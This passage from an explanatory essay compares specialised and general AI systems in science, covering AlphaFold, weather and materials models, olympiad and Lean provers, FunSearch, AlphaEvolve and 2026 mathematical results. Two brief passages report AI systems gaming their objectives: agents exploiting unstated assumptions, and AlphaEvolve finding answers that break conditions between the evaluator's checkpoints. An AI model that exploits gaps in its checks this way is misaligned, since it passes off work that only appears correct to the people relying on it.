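Some breadth helped even in matrix multiplication. Fawzi and colleagues got better results by training one network on many matrix sizes, because the network carried techniques from one size to another. In 2025 AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system built around general language models, went further and found a way to multiply 4×4 complex matrices using 48 multiplications.

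### AlphaFold 2

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding one shape in the laboratory can take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to DeepMind's head of science, Kohli (2026), in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from the amino acid sequence, usually in minutes.

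It first searches databases for related proteins, many of them from other species, and lines up their sequences. *Starting at Go* explains that amino acids which touch in the folded protein tend to change together during evolution, even if they are far apart on the chain. If one becomes bulkier, for example, its neighbour may have to become smaller. Positions that vary together are therefore likely to be close in space.

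A network called the Evoformer then updates two tables. One has a row for each related sequence and a column for each position in the chain. The other has an entry for every pair of amino acids in the protein, and these entries gradually come to describe how the two amino acids are placed relative to each other. Each of the network's 48 blocks updates both tables using attention, a mechanism that learns which other entries matter for the one it is updating. Information passes between the tables in both directions.

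The pairs also have to be consistent with one another. If amino acid A is close to B, and B is close to C, then A cannot be far from C. The Evoformer therefore updates each pair using the triangles it forms with each of the other amino acids.

Finally, a structure module gives each amino acid a position and an orientation. The amino acids all start at the same point, and the module moves and turns them step by step. At first it lets the chain break so that all the parts can move simultaneously and independently. The system then refines its prediction by feeding it back into the network several times. It also estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is.

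Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, trained the model on 128 TPU cores for about 11 days, using known structures released by April 2018 and some of AlphaFold's own predictions. An earlier version predicted structures for about 356,000 sequences, and the final model drew three-quarters of its training examples from this set. The researchers filtered the predictions by the model's own confidence rather than with a verifier, and training on them still raised accuracy considerably. This is self-improvement in the broad sense, although the researchers ran the process and did not repeat it indefinitely.

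The main test was CASP14 in 2020, a round of the biennial competition in which teams predict protein structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. AlphaFold's median backbone error was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method, with the worst-fitting 5% of each protein excluded. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* reports that nearly two-thirds of AlphaFold's predictions were comparable in quality to experimental structures. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, who helped to assess the competition, found in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021) that many were essentially indistinguishable from the measured structures.

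AlphaFold 2 was also accurate on other proteins, with a median error of 1.46 ångströms on 3,144 more recent protein chains that had no close relative in the training data. But its accuracy fell sharply when the databases held fewer than about 30 related sequences, and it was much weaker on proteins that get their shape mainly from contact with other proteins. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs.

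### What AlphaFold left open

Battleday and Gershman (2024), in *Artificial intelligence for science*, dispute the common claim that AlphaFold solved protein folding, because the original problem was to explain how a protein folds. The biochemist Christian Anfinsen had shown that a protein's amino acid sequence alone can determine its final shape. He broke the four bonds that hold a cow enzyme in shape. When they re-formed in concentrated urea, they produced a useless mixture of the 105 possible bond arrangements. In conditions like those inside the body, the mixture turned back into the working enzyme. The remaining question was how a chain reaches the right shape within milliseconds when some 10^300 shapes are possible.

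AlphaFold's designers set out to predict a protein's final shape, which is easier than predicting how it folds. This let them use a huge supply of sequence data that is informative about final shapes but not obviously about the movements that lead to them. Battleday and Gershman call this choice part of the system's genius, but they also point to its drawbacks. Without a model of the folding process, AlphaFold 2 is less reliable for antibodies, which have few useful relatives in the databases, and for predicting how a new mutation will affect a protein's shape.

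Kohli's list of open research questions includes how proteins change shape and what roles they play. Knowing a protein's structure also isn't enough to tell which drugs will work. AlphaFold 3 can suggest how a molecule might attach to a protein, but a drug must also reach the right tissue, change the course of the disease and do little harm elsewhere. Clinical trials are needed to establish whether it does.

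AlphaFold solved structure prediction for most single proteins, which was a hard open problem. This is good evidence that general AI was unnecessary for that problem, but much weaker evidence that it is unnecessary for drug discovery, where structure prediction is only one step.

### Antibiotics and weather forecasts

In 2019 Regina Barzilay's team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used a neural network to find an antibiotic. The researchers had measured whether some 2,300 molecules stopped the bacterium *E. coli* from growing, and they trained the network to predict this from a molecule's structure. They then applied it to about 6,000 compounds already investigated as possible drugs. The network picked out a molecule that researchers had abandoned as a diabetes treatment, and laboratory tests showed that it killed drug-resistant bacteria. The team named it halicin.

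A laboratory could have tested all 6,000 compounds, so AI only made that search faster and cheaper. But the team also used it to score more than 100 million other molecules, far too many to test one by one, and found further candidates.

Weather forecasting is different because an accurate method already existed. Supercomputers divide the atmosphere into cells and solve the equations of physics for each one. DeepMind's GraphCast, published in 2023, learned from 39 years of weather records instead. It takes the current weather and the weather six hours earlier, predicts the weather six hours ahead, and repeats this for 40 steps to cover ten days. It was more accurate than the leading European physics-based model on 90% of 1,380 measures, and it produced a ten-day forecast in less than a minute on one TPU.

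GraphCast makes a single forecast, but forecasters also need to know how likely other outcomes are. DeepMind's later model GenCast produces a range of forecasts and beat the leading European system of that kind on 97% of measures. In February 2025 the European forecasting centre began running its own AI model alongside its physics-based one. These AI models still depend heavily on physical models, which forecasters use to fill gaps in the historical records and to estimate the starting conditions for each forecast.

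### GNoME and the dispute over new materials

GNoME, another DeepMind system, searches for stable crystals, meaning ones that would not release energy by breaking down into other compounds. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* describes a loop in which a network picks promising crystals, a quantum-mechanical calculation estimates their energies, and the results retrain the network. Researchers already knew of about 48,000 stable crystals, 20,000 from experiments and the rest from calculation. GNoME proposed 2.2 million new ones and predicted that 380,000 of them were the most stable. Kohli likens their release to 800 years of scientific progress.

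Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) challenged such claims in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*. They examined a random sample of the 380,000 entries and found none that was at once credible, useful and novel, 404 Media reported. They also objected to the word "materials", which they reserve for substances with some demonstrated use. According to The Stack, they argued that many entries give different metals separate fixed places in the crystal, when the metals would probably be mixed. DeepMind replied that it stood by "all claims" in its paper, Silicon Republic reported.

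The objection about usefulness is a fair reply to the publicity, but GNoME was built only to predict stability. The point about mixed metals is more damaging. If it holds widely, GNoME could have predicted the calculated energies accurately and still listed many crystals that would not form as described. Smit and Garcia (2026), in *The data-only illusion in materials discovery*, argue that AI will yield real materials only when combined with deep chemical insight, because data are scarce and synthesis is complex.

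### What the successes have in common

These cases broadly fit Hassabis's conditions of a massive search space, a clear objective, and plenty of data or a simulator. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Hassabis says a problem can also qualify if researchers can convert it into a search through combinations.

People could apply AlphaZero's method to matrix multiplication only because they could describe the problem as a game. The amount of data needed varies from millions of self-play games to the 2,300 molecules used to train the model that found halicin. These cases differ most in how closely the system's objective matches what people want.

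| System | Objective | Source of examples | What the objective leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Winning | Self-play | Nothing, if the aim is to win |
| AlphaTensor | Fewest multiplications | Self-play and 5 million constructed puzzles | Actual running time, which a second version measured directly |
| AlphaFold 2 | Closeness to measured structures | About 170,000 known structures and large sequence databases | How the protein folds, moves and functions |
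| Halicin network | Stopping bacterial growth | About 2,300 tested molecules | Safety and effectiveness in patients |
| GraphCast | Closeness to recorded weather | 39 years of records | The likelihood of other outcomes |
| GNoME | Stability | Known crystals and quantum calculations | Whether anyone can make the crystal, or use it |

Changing a system's objective can close the gap between what it optimizes and what people want. Researchers rewarded a second version of AlphaTensor for speed on a particular chip, and it found a method that ran faster than Strassen's despite using more additions. Speed was a practical objective because a computer can measure it in moments, which nobody can do for a drug's safety.

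Hassabis thinks many problems meet the conditions. DeepMind chooses its problems partly because they meet these conditions, so its record can't show how common such problems are. In his Nobel lecture, Hassabis also conjectured that ordinary computers can efficiently learn any pattern found in nature. This is hard to reconcile with Wolfram's view that many natural processes have no shortcut. AlphaFold only partly supports Hassabis's conjecture, because it predicts a protein's final structure without simulating how the protein folds.

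### The easy problem and the hard problem

Battleday and Gershman argue that almost all of AI's scientific successes solve only the "easy problem" of science, in which people have already specified the input, the output and a way to score the answer. Solving an easy problem may still take years of engineering. The hard problem is to come up with the problem itself, by deciding which facts a theory should explain and what constraints it should meet. Scientists often move back and forth between the two, because they discover while attempting a solution that they have been asking the wrong question.

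AI Feynman is a program that finds formulas in tables of data. Given the masses and positions of two objects, the gravitational constant and the force between them, it can recover Newton's law of gravity. But Newton first had to work out which quantities mattered. Another program, STAHLp, "discovered" oxygen from two statements about mercury. One of the statements already listed the gas as an ingredient, but when oxygen was first discovered, most chemists in continental Europe did not think that air took part in chemical reactions.

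The description fits every system in the table. AlphaFold's designers chose to predict proteins' final shapes instead of the folding process, and people also had to set AlphaTensor's range of coefficients. Much of the dispute over GNoME is about whether people specified the right target.

Narrow systems may still be adequate for hard open problems, because most of those problems are easy in Battleday and Gershman's sense. People have already asked the question, and for a mathematical conjecture, Lean can check a proof. The argument against narrow systems is stronger where nobody has worked out how to turn the question into something a computer can score, as in much of medicine, or where the answer depends on a concept nobody has thought of yet. James Clerk Maxwell, for example, arrived at the electromagnetic field by repeatedly revising both his models and the range of phenomena he wanted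 them to explain. A narrow system with fixed inputs and outputs cannot make that kind of revision.

A general model has more freedom to do so, but it may not do it well. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) asked 12 leading models from four providers for hypotheses in two natural sciences and found that their answers converged on similar ideas. The paper attributes this to how developers train and deploy the models, rather than to a lack of scale. By contrast, Kohli reports that Google's AI co-scientist, built on the general model Gemini, has proposed biomedical hypotheses that held up in laboratory experiments. People had set its goals, though, and Kohli finds that such agents tend to exploit any assumption that scientists forget to write down.

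Hassabis also thinks the hardest part of science is asking the right question, and he suggests a way to test whether AI can do it. Developers would train an AI system only on what people knew in 1910 and see whether it came up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. In the conversation with Manyika, he said current systems would clearly fail.

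## Do general models beat specialised systems at the same task?

General models have matched or overtaken specialised systems in programming contests, medical exam questions and competition mathematics. Specialised systems still lead in chess, weather forecasting and protein structure prediction. Few of these comparisons isolate the effect of generality, because the general model was usually also newer and often larger.

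### Programming contests

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares two of the company's systems on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students with six problems worth 600 points in total. OpenAI started with o1, a general language model that reasons at length before it answers. The company trained o1 further on hard programming problems to produce o1-ioi, and researchers then wrote a strategy for the contest by hand.

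The strategy split each problem into the parts that judges score separately, and o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs for each part, along with test inputs. Programs that gave identical outputs on every test input went into one group, since correct programs must agree while wrong ones tend to differ. A scoring formula tuned on earlier contests ranked the groups and chose up to 50 programs per problem to submit.

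In the live contest, o1-ioi had ten hours, like the human contestants, and scored 213 points, which put it in the 49th percentile. Fifty submissions picked at random would have averaged 156. When OpenAI later allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362, just above the gold medal threshold of about 360. Many correct programs were therefore among the samples, but the system had difficulty identifying them.

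OpenAI then gave the same problems to o3, a general successor to o1, which scored 396 with only 50 submissions per problem. The researchers sampled about 1,000 programs per problem and submitted the 50 on which o3 had spent the most computation, without writing an elaborate strategy this time. During training, o3 had learned to check its own work, for example by writing a slow brute-force program and comparing its answers with those of a faster one.

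This result is weaker evidence for generality than it looks, because OpenAI trained o3 with much more computing power than o1 and tested it after the contest. o1-ioi was also a general model, with extra training in one subject. Specialising the same starting model helped a great deal. The extra training raised o1's rating on the contest site Codeforces from 1673 to 1807, and the hand-written strategy raised it further to 2214. The next general model, o3, reached 2724.

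Hand-written strategies were still useful after that. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues at NVIDIA (*Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, 2025) used a similar method of grouping and ranking programs to get a gold-medal score on the 2025 olympiad with gpt-oss-120b, a general model that anyone can download.

### A medical exam

In 2023 Google made Med-PaLM 2 by training a general language model further on medical questions. It answered 86.5% of questions correctly on MedQA, which is modelled on the US medical licensing exam. Later that year Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft published *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, in which GPT-4 scored 90.2% on MedQA without any special medical training.

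GPT-4 scored about 82% on MedQA when simply asked the questions, less than Med-PaLM 2. To get it past Med-PaLM 2, researchers showed it similar questions with worked answers, had it reason step by step, and took a majority vote over five attempts with the answer options in a different order each time. The worked examples came from MedQA's own training questions, so the method used medical data, although it did not change the model's weights. OpenAI has not said how much computation went into GPT-4, so it is impossible to tell whether breadth or size made up for the missing medical training. An exam is also much easier to score than the treatment of a patient.

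### How AlphaProof learns

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets school students six problems, each worth seven points, in two sessions of four and a half hours. In 2024 Google DeepMind entered two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2.

AlphaProof treats proving a theorem in Lean as a single-player game. The position is the list of facts established so far and goals still to prove. A move is a *tactic*, an instruction that advances the proof. In a proof that there is a prime larger than *n*, for example, one useful tactic introduces the smallest prime factor of *n*! + 1, where *n*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. If the tactic is valid, Lean carries it out and returns the new position. Otherwise, Lean rejects it.

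A neural network with 3 billion parameters suggests tactics and estimates how many more the proof will need. As in AlphaZero, a tree search uses these guesses to decide where to look next. According to Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, a tactic that leaves an estimated total of *n* steps, counting itself, gets the value

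*Q* = *γ*^(*n* − 1)

where *γ* is a number slightly below 1. A tactic that finishes the proof scores 1, and longer routes score less. Some tactics split a goal into several smaller ones, all of which need proofs. There the search replaces *Q* with 1 − *Q*, so that it turns to the hardest remaining part first. If that part is impossible, work on the others would be wasted.

AlphaProof's network first learned from about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of code and mathematics, and then from 300,000 examples of tactics in human-written Lean proofs. It then needed far more practice problems than people had written in Lean. DeepMind trained a version of its general model Gemini to translate about a million problems written in ordinary language, often in several ways, which produced some 80 million Lean statements. Many translations were wrong, but a wrong translation is still a precise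 statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove. Each time Lean accepted a proof or disproof, the network trained on it. This stage took about 80,000 TPU-days, or 4,000 of Google's chips running for 20 days, and the translation took another 100,000 TPU-days.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trains on variants of the problem until it can prove the original. Gemini generates hundreds of thousands of these variants, such as simpler or more general versions. On past olympiad problems outside geometry, ordinary search with 12 TPU-hours per problem solved 44%. Training on variants raised this to 58% but used 500 TPU-days per problem.

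In AlphaGeometry 2, a language model proposes extra points to add to a diagram, and a program that applies the rules of geometry deduces what follows. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that the system solved the 2024 geometry problem in 19 seconds. AlphaProof solved three more problems, including one that only five human contestants solved, but did not solve either of the two combinatorics problems. Together the systems scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal.

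### The general models of 2025

A year later, an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points, enough for gold. It read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary English. OpenAI reported the same score for its own model. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) noted that OpenAI had not officially entered the competition. According to GDN Online, three outside medallists graded its answers.

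| | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, 2024 | Gemini Deep Think, 2025 | OpenAI's model, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 28 of 42 | 35 of 42 | 35 of 42 |
| Form of the problems | Experts translated them into formal languages | Original wording | Original wording |
| Time | 19 seconds to three days per problem | Within the contest's time limit | Within the contest's time limit |
| Who or what checked the proofs | Formal checkers, then two mathematicians | Olympiad coordinators | Three former medallists |
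| Computing power used on the problems | Two to three days of extra training for each of AlphaProof's solutions | Not public | Not public |

The general models did better under stricter conditions, but the two contests had different problems, and a year of progress separated them. Elapsed time is also a poor measure of how much computation Deep Think used, because it explores many lines of reasoning in parallel. DeepMind had also adapted this version of Gemini for mathematics. Luong and Lockhart (2025) explain in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that the company trained it further on problem-solving and theorem-proving data, gave it a collection of good solutions to consult, and added hints about olympiad problems to its instructions.

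The 2025 Math Olympiad allows a fairer comparison because the systems attempted the same problems. The start-up Harmonic published formal proofs for five of the six, as many as Google and OpenAI had solved, while ByteDance's Lean-based system solved four, according to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*. Both specialised systems needed the questions rewritten in a suitable form. The specialised approach could therefore still match general models' results that year, but it was less convenient.

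By 2026, maths Olympiad scores could no longer distinguish between the leading AI systems. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that dots-note-3.0, a language model from the Chinese company RedNote, scored all 42 points. Huawei also announced a perfect score. In an informal test described in *Наздогнав людей* (InternetUA, 2026), the investor Deedy Das got perfect scores from general models made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot AI, and from a system by Axiom Math, a company that specialises in Lean proofs. Only seven of the 666 human contestants had perfect scores.

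### Writing proofs in Lean

General models have been much less successful at writing proofs that Lean accepts. On the benchmark in *MathAdv* (2026), Goedel-Prover-V2, a language model trained specially for Lean, did best, proving 22% of the statements. General models such as GPT-5.4 did noticeably worse. Specialisation also clearly improved the results of another model, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5. Its base version proved about 1%, reinforcement learning in Lean raised this to 11%, and adding a search procedure raised it to nearly 17%.

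The gap seems to come more from fluency in Lean than from mathematical ability. *LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro proved only 20% of a set of easier olympiad-style problems in 128 attempts each, and 3% of a harder set. Giving it a correct English proof to translate left both figures unchanged.

Kung and colleagues, most of them at Google, then built an agent called LEAP around the same Gemini model, without training the model further. LEAP sketches a proof in English and has the model translate it into Lean. If this fails, LEAP breaks the theorem into smaller statements called lemmas, and Lean confirms that the lemmas together would prove the theorem. LEAP stores every lemma it proves for reuse in other attempts. In a separate step, the model reviews each plan and discards those whose lemmas look no easier than the original problem. Using LEAP, Gemini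 proved 70% of the olympiad-style problems. Harmonic's specialised system Aristotle proved 48%, and Goedel-Prover-V2 by itself proved about 5%.

Results on the 2025 Putnam exam, a contest for North American undergraduates, also depended more on how the model was set up than on whether it was general.

| System | Type | Problems solved in Lean, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | General model | 0 |
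| Goedel-Prover-V2 alone | Specialised model | 0 |
| Hilbert | Gemini joined to Goedel-Prover-V2 | 4 |
| Aristotle | Specialised prover with informal reasoning | 9 |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | Model trained to use Lean's tools | 11 |
| AxiomProver | Specialised prover | 12 |
| Numina-Lean-Agent | General model with Lean tools | 12 |
| LEAP | General model with Lean tools | 12 |

The figure for Seed-Prover comes from *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026). These systems did not all have the same time or computing power. Axiom reports in *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) that its AxiomProver received the problems on exam day and solved eight before time ran out.

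### Where specialised systems still win

Chess is the clearest case of a specialised system outperforming general models. In August 2025, o3 won a tournament between general language models. Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated player, commented on the final and estimated o3's rating at about 1,200, the level of a casual club player. Stockfish, a specialised chess engine, is rated above 3,500. Under the standard rating formula, a gap of 2,300 points means that o3 would score about one point in every 560,000 games. Newer general models may play better, but Stockfish examines tens of millions of positions a second, far more than a language model can by writing out its reasoning in words.

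In protein structure prediction, the leading teams at the latest completed CASP competition, whose assessments appeared in 2025, built their methods on AlphaFold. DeepMind's specialised weather model WeatherNext 2, released in November 2025, beat its specialised predecessor on 99.9% of the combinations of weather variable and forecast length that DeepMind tested. Specialised systems lead in both fields, but these results don't measure by how much, because general language models have not seriously competed in either.

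All three fields have plenty of data that isn't text. A chatbot can give a better forecast by looking one up than by making its own, and a general model can likewise run Stockfish or AlphaFold as a tool. A general model with such tools might match the specialised systems on every task, but it would be relying on those systems to do so.

### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that AI researchers repeatedly make the mistake of building their own understanding of a subject into their programs. This helps for a while, but as computing power gets cheaper, simpler methods that can make use of it do better. His examples include chess and Go, where search and self-play overtook programs built on human strategy, as well as speech recognition and computer vision. He concluded that search and learning are the two methods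 that keep improving as computation grows.

The contest strategy behind o1-ioi closely fits Sutton's pattern. OpenAI's researchers worked out how to test and group programs, and within months a model with more training had learned similar methods without researchers specifying them.

Sutton's bitter lesson is about general *methods*, and a general method can produce a narrow system. AlphaZero, for example, relies on search and learning, yet each of its networks plays a single game. The lesson therefore counts against hand-written rules like EQP's, but it does not imply, as people often assume, that a model trained on everything will beat one trained on the task at hand.

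The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected in his reply, *A Better Lesson*, that human ingenuity has moved elsewhere instead of disappearing. Networks that recognise images succeeded partly because their designers built in the assumption that an object looks the same wherever it is in the picture. AlphaFold 2 is even better evidence for Brooks's view, because its designers built in special treatment of triangles and of related sequences from other species. They couldn't overcome the shortage of known structures just by spending more, because each new structure took laboratory work. Where data is scarce, built-in knowledge has to make up for some of the missing examples. Sutton's defenders can point out that AlphaFold 3 dropped some of these special features and still improved, although it kept the treatment of triangles.

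The disagreement is partly about timescale. Sutton's claim is about the long run, as computation keeps getting cheaper. A laboratory that needs an answer this year, with the hardware and data it has, may do best with a specialised design of the kind Sutton expects to lose eventually.

### Transfer or scale?

When a general model does beat a specialised one, the reason may be transfer, meaning that what the model learns in one field makes it better in another. It may also be scale. General models attract far more money than specialised ones, so they get more data and computing power, and might win even if what they learned in other fields didn't help.

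If general models do better because of their scale, a specialised model with the same resources should do just as well. General AI would then be unnecessary for these tasks, and its only advantage would be lower cost. If general models do better because they transfer learning from other fields, a specialised model might lack something that no amount of training in its own field could supply.

Most of the comparisons above don't separate the effect of generality from the effect of scale. OpenAI attributes o3's improvement to more reinforcement learning, which is a form of scale. GPT-4 and Med-PaLM 2 came from different companies with different budgets. Goedel-Prover-V2 has 32 billion parameters, and Gemini is probably many times larger.

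The cleanest test would be to train two models with equal resources, one on a broad mixture and one on a single field. Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues at Cohere came close in *To Code, or Not To Code?* (2024). They trained language models on the same total amount of data but varied how much of it was computer code. Compared with a model trained only on text, one also trained on code did up to 8.2% better on reasoning tasks in ordinary language. So training in one field can improve performance in another, at least from code to reasoning in words, though the effect was modest and the models were tiny by current standards.

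Transfer can come from closely related fields. AlphaProof was trained on code and mathematical text before it learned any Lean, yet it still does only one thing. LEAP seems to depend on a wider range of abilities, since its model must plan in English, write code, read error messages and criticise its own plans. Kung and colleagues see these as the strengths that general models add. But no one has shown that a model must also know medicine or law to have them. A much narrower system than Gemini, trained heavily on mathematics, programming and the English needed to discuss both, might do as well.

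### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Hybrid systems combine a general model with specialised components. DeepMind's FunSearch, from 2023, used a language model and a verifier to search for computer programs.

One of its targets was the cap set problem, which can be pictured with a pack of 6,561 cards. Each card has a different combination of eight features, such as colour and shape, and each feature has three possible values. Three cards form a line if, for each feature, their values are all the same or all different. The problem is to collect as many cards as possible without any three forming a line. The largest known collection had 496 cards.

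FunSearch searched for a good rule for prioritising the cards, rather than for the collection itself. A person wrote the program that went through the cards in order of priority and took each one that didn't complete a line. The language model wrote variations on existing rules, and the verifier ran each one and counted the cards it collected. The best rules went back to the model as examples for the next round. Eventually one of them collected 512 cards.

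Searching among programs has an advantage over searching among collections, because short programs can often produce the most symmetrical mathematical objects but not most of the mediocre alternatives. A language model also proposes changes that make sense as code, so the search wastes less time than it would with random edits.

AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in 2025, applies the same idea on a larger scale. A person supplies a problem description, a simple starting program, and an evaluator, which is code that scores any proposed program. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports that AlphaEvolve can rewrite files of several hundred lines using only thousands of language model suggestions, while FunSearch needed millions from a small model to evolve a function of 10 to 20 lines. AlphaEvolve also does better with the best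 language models, whereas FunSearch gained nothing from larger ones.

AlphaEvolve can maintain several approaches at once by evolving separate populations of programs or by keeping the best program of each type (*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, 2026). Otherwise, the search could settle too early on variations of one decent idea.

Alexander Novikov and colleagues reported AlphaEvolve's first results in a 2025 white paper. Besides finding the new way to multiply 4×4 matrices, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solutions to about three-quarters of some 50 open mathematical problems and found better ones for about a fifth. It also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which freed an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity worldwide.

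AlphaEvolve sped up the training of Gemini, the model it runs on, by finding a better way to divide large matrix multiplications into pieces that suit Google's chips. That part of the code became 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. This is a slight form of self-improvement, because engineers chose the target and put the result into use, and a 1% saving does not make the next saving easier to find.

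### Sixty-seven problems

Georgiev, Terence Tao and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known results in most cases, improved on several and fell short in others. They think experts using more traditional methods could probably have matched some of the improvements. AlphaEvolve's advantage was that they could apply it quickly to many problems, since preparing each one usually took no more than a few hours.

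In most of the experiments, AlphaEvolve evolved programs that search for an answer instead of programs that state one. Each search program might get 100 seconds to improve on the best answer so far. One slow call to the language model could therefore produce a program that quickly searched millions of candidates.

The most interesting results came when AlphaEvolve looked for a pattern that works at every size. Take a three-dimensional grid with *p* points along each edge, where *p* is a prime number and lines that leave one side re-enter at the opposite side. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every possible direction, and the problem is to make one with as few points as possible. For every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found a Kakeya set with at most

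*p*³/4 + 7*p*²/8 − 1/8

points. When *p* is 13, this is 697 of the grid's 2,197 points. It is a slight refinement of what mathematicians already knew. Gemini Deep Think then proved that the construction works, and AlphaProof turned that proof into Lean. In four dimensions, the proof involved more advanced mathematics and was too hard for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand.

AlphaEvolve's results depended a great deal on the people using it. On a related problem, it at first found only weak constructions. When the researchers told it that a better size was possible, without saying how to reach it, it immediately did much better and eventually matched that size. It also always performed much better for a user who was an expert on the problem than for a non-expert. AlphaEvolve also exploited any gaps in the evaluator. For example, if the evaluator checked a condition only at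 certain points, it would find an answer that broke the condition between them.

Getting the set-up right can take far longer than a few hours. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months discovering unstated constraints and adjusting the scoring to steer AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions. In these projects, people were still solving what Battleday and Gershman call the hard problem.

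Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding results that were already within reach of current mathematics but had not been found because nobody had taken the time to look for the right combination of standard ideas. They would not choose it for problems that need a deep new insight. Their judgment applies to AlphaEvolve as it was in 2025, and is weak evidence about general models used in other ways, which proved much harder theorems in 2026.

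### Does a hybrid count as narrow or general?

Supporters of both narrow and general AI can cite systems like AlphaEvolve as evidence. Supporters of narrow AI can argue that AlphaEvolve needs a precise goal and a verifier, and that its only output is code that scores well. Supporters of general AI can argue that it relies on Gemini, a general model, for ideas, and that the same system works on geometry, chip design and data centres.

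In *Quo Vadis?*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) classifies scientific AI by its role in research and counts any system built for a narrowly defined task as specialised, whatever its components. On that view, AlphaProof is specialised even though a general model wrote its practice problems. This is a sensible way to describe how scientists use AI, but it obscures whether anyone had to build a general model first.

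A better test is to remove the general model or replace it with a weaker one, and see what the system can still do. FunSearch easily counts as nearly narrow, because a small language model that wrote short pieces of code was enough. For AlphaEvolve, the result depends on the problem. On one fairly simple problem, Georgiev and colleagues found that a cheap model needed about twice as many attempts as an expensive one but still beat the published record for a few dollars. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system of the same type, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks, which suggests that much of these systems' performance comes from the search and the evaluator.

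LEAP depends almost entirely on Gemini, since without it only Lean and a system for storing its work would remain. AlphaProof depends on Gemini in part. Its own network and search solved 44% of the past olympiad problems without using Gemini during the attempts, but it had learned from 80 million statements that Gemini had translated. People had written only a few thousand.

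## How did AI systems solve famous mathematical problems in 2026?

Between May and November 2026, AI systems settled several of the best-known open questions in mathematics. Two of them, the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis, are among the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. People used the systems in different ways. OpenAI ran thousands of agents on Navier–Stokes for four days, and a month later it published hundreds of results that mostly came from one agent and one prompt. Alpöge worked with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis for about six weeks.

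### The Erdős unit distance conjecture

If *n* points lie on a flat sheet, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? Points spaced one unit apart in a row give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives almost 2*n*. In 1946, Paul Erdős found that a grid gives more pairs if the unit is a distance that occurs in many directions. On a grid of whole numbers, a point far from the edges has 12 others at distance 5. Four are in its row and column, and the other eight are in slanting directions, because 3² + 4² = 5². Shrinking the grid by a factor of five makes these distances one unit and gives almost 6*n* pairs.

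Larger grids contain distances that occur in even more directions, but the number of directions grows slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. More precisely, for any fixed *δ* above zero, the number of pairs should stay below *n*^(1 + *δ*) once *n* is large enough.

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. The model proved that, for some fixed positive *δ*, there are arrangements with more than *n*^(1 + *δ*) pairs for infinitely many values of *n*. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that *δ* can be 0.014. The points of Erdős's grid correspond to the numbers *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with number systems of many more dimensions, which have far more elements of length one, and mapped them onto the plane. The proof that suitable number systems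 exist uses algebraic number theory, which few people had connected with the problem.

OpenAI described the model as a general-purpose reasoning model that it had not trained specially for mathematics. Staff gave it a collection of Erdős's problems, including this one. Outside mathematicians checked the proof by reading it and wrote a companion paper to explain it. OpenAI did not say how much computation the model used.

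### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how water, air and other fluids move. The main one is

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u* · ∇)*u* = *ν*Δ*u* − ∇*p* + *f*

where *u* is the velocity at each point, *p* is the pressure, *f* is any outside force, and *ν* is the fluid's viscosity. The term (*u* · ∇)*u* describes how the flow carries its own motion along, which can concentrate the motion in a smaller and smaller region. The viscosity term *ν*Δ*u* spreads it out again. The prize question is whether viscosity always wins in three dimensions, or whether a flow that starts out smooth can develop a singularity, where the velocity grows without limit in a finite time.

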